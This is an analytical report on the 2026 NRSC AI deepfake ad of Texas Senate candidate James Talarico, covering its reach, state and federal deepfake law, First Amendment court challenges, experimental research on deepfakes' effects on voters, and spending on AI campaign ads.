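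The Talarico ad's audience is hard to estimate from the committee's earlier AI ads, which drew anywhere from a few thousand views to almost 500,000 for the Schumer video in its first hours. The Talarico ad received more press coverage than most of them, so it probably drew more views than the least watched, but that is a guess.

It is also unclear whether the NRSC paid to show the ad to anyone. The committee and the Examiner both called it a "digital ad," a term campaigns use both for videos they pay to place and for videos they just post. The NRSC didn't mention a budget or a placement in its press release. Citizens for Sanity, by contrast, was reportedly spending "six figures" on its June campaign. Political groups often publicize a large purchase because it is news in itself, so the NRSC's silence is weak evidence that it didn't make one. A small purchase, perhaps to reach particular voters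 in Texas, could easily have gone unreported.

Meta's and Google's public libraries of the political ads they sell could settle the question, as could the NRSC's spending reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The FEC filings would be harder to use because a payment to a media firm need not identify the ad. The Wesleyan Media Project estimated that campaigns spent over $137 million on AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026), but nothing connects any of that money to this ad.

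### How critics helped to spread it

On March 12, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, posted about the ad on X, calling such deepfakes "dangerous and wrong" and asking for protections "not just for politics, but for all Americans that could be targeted." IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* reproduced the post, which ends with a link to an attached picture or video. If Kim attached the ad or a still from it, he was also showing it to his own followers.

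Dale published his report for CNN that week, and CNN's wire service distributed it to local stations, including KEYT in Santa Barbara, California. IBTimes UK retold much of it. Reuters published a story on March 28, more than two weeks after the ad's release, and The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, carried it.

Reuters opened by describing the video as a viewer would see it, including the sentence about radicalized white men, the whispered echo and "So true. So true", before explaining that Talarico had never filmed any of it. Someone who never saw the ad could therefore learn the first statement it shows him reading, and one of its invented remarks, from an article warning about deepfakes. Wide coverage is not necessarily useful to the committee, since few people in Santa Barbara or Karachi can vote in a Texas Senate race, but many Texans follow the national news too.

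Dale wrote that the NRSC, "like others, sees little downside to deepfakes in ads," because outrage and news stories about a fake also draw attention to its message. This summary is his own, but it fits what a source familiar with the committee's thinking told him, that AI was a "consistently effective" way to highlight what opponents had said. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected other campaigns to imitate the tactic. She described "a kind of competitive boundary-pushing," in which campaigns copy what works because they fear being at a disadvantage.

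The reasoning fits this ad unusually well because journalists had to confirm that Talarico had written the posts. All those who covered the ad carefully criticized the committee's method but also confirmed that most of its material was authentic.

Coverage also had a drawback for the committee. Anyone who first heard of the ad from CNN knew before watching that the man on the screen was fake, which the committee had not clearly told viewers in advance.

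Republicans have also defended AI videos as a way around the press. A spokesperson for Mike Collins, whose campaign made the Ossoff deepfake, told Reuters that such tactics "pierce through lopsided legacy media coverage." Legacy media coverage, however, helped spread the Talarico ad from its first evening, when the NRSC gave it to a newspaper.

Sharing an attack can also help its target. The Bulwark reported that Talarico's "I approve this message" repost of a Senate Republican attack did six times as well as the original. He controlled the second round of publicity in that case, but after the deepfake, most of it came from Democrats and reporters explaining what was wrong with the ad.

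### The Texas law

Texas was the first state to pass a law on deepfakes in elections, according to TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024). The law took effect in September 2019 as part of Section 255.004 of the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*. Anyone who makes a "deep fake video" in order to hurt a candidate or sway the result commits a crime if they also release it, or have someone else release it, "within 30 days of an election." The code defines a deep fake video as one "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality." The offense is a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail.

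The ad's timing was enough to protect the NRSC in March, because the law applied only "within 30 days of an election." The Republican runoff on May 26 was 76 days away, and the general election on November 3 was 237 days away. Dale and Common Dreams both took the phrase to mean the days before an election, which makes more sense in a law about influencing results. Read literally, it could also cover the days after, and Talarico had won his primary only eight days before the ad's release, but courts usually resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

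October 4 was the first day of the 30-day period before the general election. If the video was still on X then, a prosecutor could have argued that the committee was still causing its distribution, but the law's wording leaves that unclear. A supporter who only reposted the ad in October would not have committed the offense, because it requires the same person to create the video and cause its publication.

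A prosecutor would also have had to prove intent to deceive. The code contains no exemption for labeled videos, but the NRSC could have cited its label, its press release and the phrase "dramatic reading" as evidence that it wasn't trying to fool anyone. The prosecutor's strongest evidence in response would have been the faint label and the six invented remarks.

The law's text is less definite than Common Dreams' description of it as "limited to state races." Under *Tex. Election Code Section 251.006*, the title that includes the deepfake law "does not apply to a candidate for an office of the federal government." *Texas Regulations § 20.11 Federal Candidates and Officeholders* similarly exempts federal candidates and officeholders from the laws that the Texas Ethics Commission enforces. Cornyn and Paxton, as Senate candidates, could have relied on these provisions, but the NRSC is a party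 committee, and neither provision mentions committees.

A court might still agree with Common Dreams, because it would be odd to let candidates publish deepfakes of each other but prosecute their party for doing so in the same race. The NRSC could also have argued that federal campaign law overrides state law in federal elections. The law therefore very probably gave Talarico no protection at any time of year, although its text does not settle the question.

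Subsection (b) of Section 255.004, which has no time limit, makes it an offense to knowingly represent that a campaign communication comes from "a source other than its true source." Somebody could argue that a video in which Talarico seems to address the camera falsely presents itself as his, although the NRSC logo in the corner is evidence against that. A bigger obstacle would have been *Ex parte Stafford*, a 2023 decision in which a Texas appeals court held subsection (b) unconstitutional. The state's highest criminal court agreed that August to review the decision.

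*Stafford* did not concern the deepfake clause, which was still in the code in August 2026. But subsection (b) was also still there, so a provision's presence in the code does not prove that prosecutors can enforce it.

### Attempts to extend it

Texas legislators had tried several times to extend the deepfake law before the NRSC made its ad. Johnson's *S.B. No. 1044*, proposed in 2023, would have lengthened the law's 30-day period to 90 days. The state Senate passed a version, but it did not become law. The ad would have fallen within 90 days before the May runoff, though it is unclear whether that runoff should count for Talarico, a Democrat who wasn't in it.

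In 2025, González's *H.B. No. 401* proposed simply deleting the time limit. Talarico filed a longer bill, *H.B. No. 2795*, which would have done the same and shares much of its wording with Johnson's. Talarico's bill would have taken effect on September 1, 2025, six months before the NRSC released its deepfake of him.

Talarico's bill would also have created a lesser offense for deceptive altered images. A clear label would have been a defense to that offense, and the bill excluded cartoons, caricatures and other pictures that a reasonable viewer would recognize as satire. Neither protection extended to video, so a label would not have been a complete defense for an ad like the NRSC's. But the bill kept both the requirement of intent to deceive and the exclusion for federal candidates, so even if it had passed, a case against the committee would have been uncertain.

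Another bill in the Texas Legislature that year would have widened the offense to cover AI-generated images, audio and text while keeping the 30-day window. West's *S.B. No. 228* would have created a separate offense for political advertising that used generative AI to manipulate a candidate's appearance, speech or conduct. Common Dreams reported that the reforms had some bipartisan support but failed in the Republican-controlled Legislature. As of August 2026, the code listed no change to the deepfake clause since 2019.

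### Federal law

Reuters reported that no federal regulation constrained AI in political messaging. The closest federal rule is a ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation," which forbids a candidate for federal office, or someone working for one, to pose as acting for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. Another part of the ban applies to everyone but covers only fraudulent fundraising, and the synthetic Talarico does not ask for money.

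Public Citizen petitioned the FEC in July 2023 to clarify that the ban covers deceptive deepfakes. In a joint comment, 52 members of Congress supported such rules and also asked for disclaimers on AI ads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*. The commission decided on September 19, 2024, not to write new regulations. It instead adopted an interpretive rule explaining how the existing ones apply, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). The rule took effect a week later, when the FEC published it as *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024).

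The Federal Election Commission considers the ban "technology neutral," so a candidate who commits this kind of fraud with AI breaks the law just as one who forges a letter would. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) described the forbidden ads as ones that look or sound as if an opponent had authorized them. The commission adopted this position by a vote of 5 to 1, with the Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, opposed.

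This gave Talarico little basis for a complaint. The ban on impersonating an opponent applies to candidates and their staff and agents. The NRSC is not a candidate and, as far as is known, was not acting for one here. Sean Cooksey, then the commission's chairman, cited in his statement on the decision a comment by the law firm Holtzman Vogel, which argued that the provision concerns false claims of campaign authority and is "not a general false statements prohibition." On that reading, the NRSC could attribute invented words to Talarico without breaking this law, provided it did not pretend that the ad came from him, and the video carried the committee's logo.

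Weissman read the commission's authority more broadly, arguing in Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* that its power over fraudulent misrepresentation fits deepfakes exactly. He accused the commission of preparing to "punt." His interpretation makes some sense for the Talarico ad, since a deepfake of a candidate speaking in the first person impersonates him more directly than a forged letter does. But Weissman would still have had to explain how a rule for candidates applies to a party committee.

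When a political committee pays to place an ad on another company's website or app, federal rules require a written notice of who paid for it and whether a candidate authorized it. The committee's own website also needs a notice, but a video it posts for free on its X account does not. If the NRSC only posted the ad on X, no federal rule required it to identify itself in the video, though it did. A sponsor notice would not have told viewers that the ad used AI. Axios reported in June that campaigns disclose their use of AI voluntarily and that Democrats wanted to change this if they won control of Congress.

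### Platform rules

Reuters reported that X and Meta label some AI-generated content and that both had replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, which X calls Community Notes. It is unclear whether X labeled the Talarico ad or whether users attached a note. Common Dreams mentioned no warning besides the watermark. X may have added nothing when the Common Dreams reporter looked, or the reporter may have been describing only the video itself. Users could also have added a note later.

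The other large platforms have stricter rules for advertisers than for ordinary users. Google began requiring disclosure of realistic synthetic content in election ads in November 2023, and Meta adopted a similar requirement for political ads in January 2024. Google's YouTube began asking ordinary users to disclose realistic AI-generated videos in March 2024. These rules would have applied to the Talarico ad only if the NRSC had used those platforms. The committee would have had little reason to avoid those platforms, since it had already put "AI GENERATED" on the video.

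### The case for regulation and the free speech objection

In arguing for regulation, Weissman called political deepfakes "a profound threat to our democracy" because he believed voters have no realistic way to tell them from real video. Sandra Cai, who founded a company that detects deepfakes, argued that correction comes too late: "By the time a viewer questions what they saw, the impression is already made." Her company has a commercial interest in the problem, but the experiments on warnings give her argument some support.

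Some conservatives shared the concern. After the Citizens for Sanity ad in June, Frank DeVito, of the right-wing Napa Legal Institute, called Talarico "awful" but said it was "not good" to generate video of an opponent saying or doing things he hadn't. Dale also noted bipartisan calls for federal rules.

The objection to deepfake laws is that the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. It often protects false speech too. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about receiving military medals. When a law restricts speech based on its content, the government usually has to prove that the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. Several states' deepfake laws have failed this test.

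Judge John A. Mendez struck down California's law against deceptive election content in August 2025. According to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025), he found that the law "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker and targets constitutionally protected speech." The law exempted satire only if the satirist added a disclaimer in a prescribed format.

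Mendez had already rejected a second California law, which required platforms to deal with election deepfakes. He based that ruling on Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. California appealed, and the challengers filed their answer on March 11, 2026, the day the NRSC released its ad, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* by HLLI, the legal group representing one of the challengers.

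Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law on January 30, 2026, in a case brought by the Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site. The law applied to anyone who recklessly distributed "materially deceptive media" while disregarding the risk of harm to a candidate's reputation or chances (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Park found that it discriminated by content and speaker and restricted "constitutionally protected political speech" (The Washington Times, 2026).

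A week after the Talarico ad appeared, Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, calling it a victory for satire over an overly broad law. Almost every effective attack ad risks harming a candidate's reputation, since that is its purpose, so when a law is based on that risk, only the question of deception limits which attack ads it covers.

Montana had a milder law, which allowed AI-generated attacks on candidates but required a disclaimer on them during the last 60 days before an election, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters found that this law, too, probably violated the First Amendment. Her order protects only the former state legislator and the political committee that sued, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026). But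 the ruling is a bad sign for other states, because most of the 28 that had passed laws on AI in political ads by March 2026 had chosen disclosure over a ban.

Minnesota's ban has survived so far for procedural reasons. In February 2026, a federal appeals court let the state keep enforcing it because a Republican legislator had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X is also suing over the law, but a judge refused it an early victory because X had not shown that the law could harm the company, Weld reported in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025). Neither court upheld the ban against the free speech objection.

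The Texas clause is narrower than Hawaii's law because it requires intent to deceive rather than recklessness, applies only to video and covers only 30 days. But it carries possible jail time and has no exception for satire. Reuters described the state laws as "largely untested." Deleting the time limit, as González and Talarico proposed, would have made the Texas clause harder to defend in court.

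The NRSC's ad would be a difficult test case for either side. Most of its script is a politician's own published words, which campaigns can freely quote, and the ad is labeled. A law broad enough to forbid the whole ad would restrict much of that legitimate speech. A law against only fabricated statements in a real candidate's voice would be more likely to survive in court, but it would still allow a deepfake of Talarico reading his own posts.

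## What is known about the ad's effect

It is unknown whether the ad changed anyone's opinion of Talarico. Press accounts of the ad include no polls or ad tests, and the experiments on political deepfakes described below used other videos. The NRSC may have tested the ad privately, as campaigns often do, but does not seem to have released any results.

Reuters wrote that AI ads like this one "appear to be effective," according to political strategists and experts. In support, it cited a 2025 study in the *Journal of Creative Communications* that, by Reuters's summary, found that people struggle to identify deepfakes and that such videos affect their opinions.

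The summary is accurate, but *Artificial Intelligence and Political Deepfakes* (Momeni, 2025) is a study of the comments under a deepfake of Hillary Clinton on Instagram, not an experiment. Comments can show that some viewers thought the video was real. They are a poor measure of how much it changed anyone's mind, because a comment rarely reveals what its writer thought of Clinton beforehand, and people who comment on a video of her probably had strong views already.

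### Experiments on politicians' reputations

Experiments give firmer evidence that a deepfake can hurt the politician it shows. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested 2,085 people with fake videos that linked an innocent politician to a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Both deepfakes and "cheapfakes," which use traditional video editing, did substantial damage to the politician, as measured by participants' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions.

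The prejudice scandal seems closest to the NRSC's ad, which presents Talarico as hostile to white men. But Dan's politician was innocent, whereas Talarico did write the posts.

In an experiment by Michael Hameleers and his colleagues, deepfakes lowered viewers' opinions of Nancy Pelosi and a Dutch politician even though viewers doubted the videos. According to Petrova, opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician. Those who already disliked the politician hardly changed their ratings, which were low to begin with. Americans who saw the video twice thought even less of Pelosi, although they found it no more believable the second time.

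Hameleers and his colleagues wrote messages that contradicted what both politicians were known for. Pelosi, for instance, seemed to sympathize with the people who had broken into the Capitol, which gave her supporters good reason to be shocked. Talarico's supporters had less reason to be shocked, because the ad showed him agreeing with things he had written, and many of his supporters probably agreed with them too. Voters who knew little about him were the most likely to be surprised.

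It is less clear how people respond to a fake that fits the politician's known views. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) wrote in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* that researchers did not clearly understand how responses vary with how plausible a deepfake is and how extreme its message is.

In the two experiments on reputation, Hameleers and his colleagues found that a fact-check failed to repair the damage, while Dan found that one reduced it substantially and sometimes eliminated it. Neither result applies easily to the Talarico ad, because an honest fact-check would have to confirm that the posts were real.

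Deepfakes can also change opinions on an issue. Researchers at Utah Valley University asked 632 people how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure, showed them one of four videos (two real, two deepfakes) arguing for or against it, and then asked again. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) reports that the researchers found no statistically significant difference in opinion change between the real videos and the deepfakes. With perhaps 160 people per video, they could easily have missed a modest difference. The study is also weak evidence about attack ads, because its videos weren't meant to discredit the people speaking in them.

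### The deepfake compared with the posts as text

Some voters would have disliked Talarico if the NRSC had only printed the same five passages over his photograph, so the deepfake's own effect is whatever the fake video added. The best guide to that is research that compares a fake video with the same message in writing, and three studies that did so reached different results.

In Dan's experiment, the text-only fakes did not do the damage that the videos did, which suggests that the video format caused most of it.

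*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* describes an experiment with 443 people in Ireland, according to Hedrih (2025) in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. The researchers had a first-year undergraduate quickly make political deepfakes with tools anyone can find online, then compared the videos with the same misinformation as text and as synthetic audio. The deepfakes gave some participants false memories of fictitious scandals, and in some cases reduced their stated willingness to vote for the politician, by 20 percent at most. But the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after they told participants the truth.

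Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, likewise found little advantage for video. They ran their experiments in the fall of 2020 with 5,724 Americans, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. In the first experiment, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some also came across an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, audio clip, text or skit by an impersonator. The deepfake deceived about 42 percent of those who saw it, and text and audio were roughly as credible.

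These results may conflict less than they seem to, because Barari and colleagues tested whether people believed the scandal, while Dan measured what they thought of the politician afterward. A video could be no more believable than a text and still leave a worse impression. Hany Farid made much the same claim about the Talarico ad but had not tested it.

The written versions in these experiments were false too, but Talarico's posts are real. The posts could therefore do more harm as plain text than an invented scandal does, and the deepfake would then add less.

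On the other hand, experimenters show their material to every participant. Outside an experiment, few Texans would have stopped to read five old posts on a plain background, and few reporters would have written about them again. The deepfake's biggest advantage may have been that people watched it at all, which experiments of this kind aren't designed to measure.

A proper test of the ad would need four groups of Texas voters: one that sees nothing, one that reads the posts, one that watches the synthetic Talarico read them without comment, and one that watches the ad as released. Comparing the second and third groups would measure what the face and voice add. Comparing the third and fourth would measure what the six remarks and the sound effects add. Based on the other experiments, a small advantage over plain text seems more likely than a large one, but Dan's result is a good reason not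 to rule out a large one.

### Could the ad have backfired?

FiftyPlusOne argued in June 2026 that AI attack ads may help their targets. Its writer cited research in which disclaimers made voters distrust an ad's message. The writer applied this finding to a later video of Talarico singing about trans children, suggesting that viewers might become more skeptical that he held such views and might stay skeptical when a more credible ad made the same claim. The writer also speculated that these videos mainly appeal to online influencers who already support the sponsor's side and can bring in attention and donations.

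The argument is stronger for an invented song than for the NRSC's ad, because a skeptical viewer who checked the posts would find them.

Voters say they dislike the tactic. In a survey of 1,568 likely voters by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, around nine in ten called it "completely unacceptable" to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, Shuham reported. Whether the video carried a disclosure made no difference. The NRSC could answer that Talarico did say most of what is in its ad, but the six invented remarks are exactly what respondents were asked about. Voters can also condemn a tactic in a survey and still vote for the party that uses it.

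### The later AI ads and Talarico's replies

Later AI ads made the effect of the NRSC's ad even harder to isolate. In June 2026, the conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity posted six over several days. One shows Talarico in a dress like Julie Andrews' in *The Sound of Music*, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about "changing the gender of all your offspring." Another shows him as a disheveled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary," nearly the same words the deepfake Talarico read aloud in the NRSC's March ad. A third shows him unrolling a welcome mat at the border while men with tattoos and guns cheer.

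By June 22, the ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, according to PolitiFact. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, so probably fewer than 1.4 million people saw them. PolitiFact found the song's claim inaccurate because Talarico had said in an interview on June 8 that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

The Bulwark (2026) described two bad options for Talarico's campaign. The campaign could draw attention to the musical ad by condemning it or threatening to sue, or it could say nothing and let the ad spread unanswered. When PolitiFact asked, Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, accused Paxton and "special interests in DC" of "distorting James Talarico's likeness with AI" because they could not win on the facts. Ennis had made a similar complaint about deepfakes in March, after the NRSC's ad.

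An AI ad about surgery followed in August, and the Paxton ad that Talarico complained had put words in his mouth came in September. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts also worried that voters who see many fakes will begin to doubt real footage. Such doubt could have helped Talarico, since some of the most damaging material about him was real.

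By October, Republican ads were portraying Talarico as a radical who defaced Bibles. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) mentioned defaced Bibles alongside AI scenes from other ads, including a board game with a "Death to America" card.

Talarico then ran ads about the fakes. In one, which Shuham described, Talarico walks through a dim warehouse among television sets playing the Republican attacks. He denies being a member of the Chinese Communist Party or supporting "sex change surgeries for kids," and says he doesn't "have to use AI, because the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough." Another ad accuses Paxton of "selling off Texas" for data centers and carries the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI."

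Shuham saw this as part of a wider pattern in which Republicans were embracing AI ads, while Democrats mostly avoided making them and tried to use the Republican ones as evidence that Republicans could not be trusted. The drawback was that Talarico had to replay the attacks to answer them, but by October he may have decided that most voters had already seen them.

Talarico could flatly deny belonging to the Chinese Communist Party, but a denial would have been an awkward reply to the NRSC's ad because he had written the post calling radicalized white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat. He could have denied saying "So true, so true," but that would have invited people to ask whether he still agreed with the post.

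### Total spending on AI ads

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising, counted AI ads throughout the 2026 campaign. Its totals grew quickly:

| Date | Ads | Spending | From the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | Not stated |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 83% of spending |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 88% of spending |
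| After the election | Not stated | $187 million | 90% of ads |

The October figures come from Shuham and from Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026), which quotes Solender.

The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counts any ad that the researchers found to be "generated or enhanced" with AI, so an ad with a synthetic background could qualify without showing a fake politician. The count includes ads on broadcast television, streaming television and digital platforms. The researchers found the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing, and used estimates of the spending on each from the tracking firm AdImpact.

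The researchers warned that they were surely missing some ads that used AI, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose it. In September, 69 percent of the ads they had identified carried no AI disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending. If the NRSC posted its Talarico ad on X without paying to promote it, the ad would add little or nothing to the spending total, however many people watched it.

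The $187 million figure comes from a Poynter story that Deck (2026) summarized in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Deck doesn't say who made the estimate or what it includes, but describes the sum as more than 3,000 times the amount spent in 2024. Wesleyan estimated 2024 spending at $50,000, and $187 million is about 3,700 times that, so the later figure is probably Wesleyan's own count, extended to the end of the campaign. If so, campaigns spent some $50 million on AI ads in roughly the last three weeks.

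### The November result

Talarico defeated Paxton on November 3. It was the first Democratic victory in any statewide election in Texas since 1994, according to Cobler. Without the NRSC's ad, he might have won by more, or by less if the ad backfired.

The election result can't be used to determine the ad's effect, partly because Talarico's opponent was Paxton. Republican leaders had wanted a different nominee, and Paxton's years of legal and ethical controversies were still an issue in the general election. A voter who disliked Talarico's old posts could still have preferred him to Paxton.

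The contest also became the most expensive Senate race in the country, so an 85-second online video from March was competing with eight months of advertising from both sides. In Hameleers' experiment, the damage from a deepfake had largely faded within a week. It may have lasted longer in Texas because other Republicans constantly repeated the same posts, but in that case the lasting damage would be hard to attribute to the deepfake.

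Voters asked in November what had put them off Talarico would probably struggle to tell one fake from another, since even people who wrote about the ads mixed them up. KSL reported that the NRSC's deepfake came out a few days after the Citizens for Sanity video, but it actually came out three months before.

Republicans' poor results also extended well beyond Texas. In an NPR review published after the election, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) called their losses "bruising" and Talarico one of the midterms' "most deepfaked candidates." Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try.

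The election results alone do not fully support the headline of NPR's review. Republicans spent far more than Democrats on AI ads and lost many races, but a bad year for the party would have hurt its candidates whatever ads they ran, and some of them might have lost by more without AI.

The Bulwark had drawn a similarly weak inference when it used a poll about the government shutdown to judge the NRSC's Schumer deepfake. Voters had many reasons for their views on the shutdown besides a 30-second video, and most had probably never seen it.
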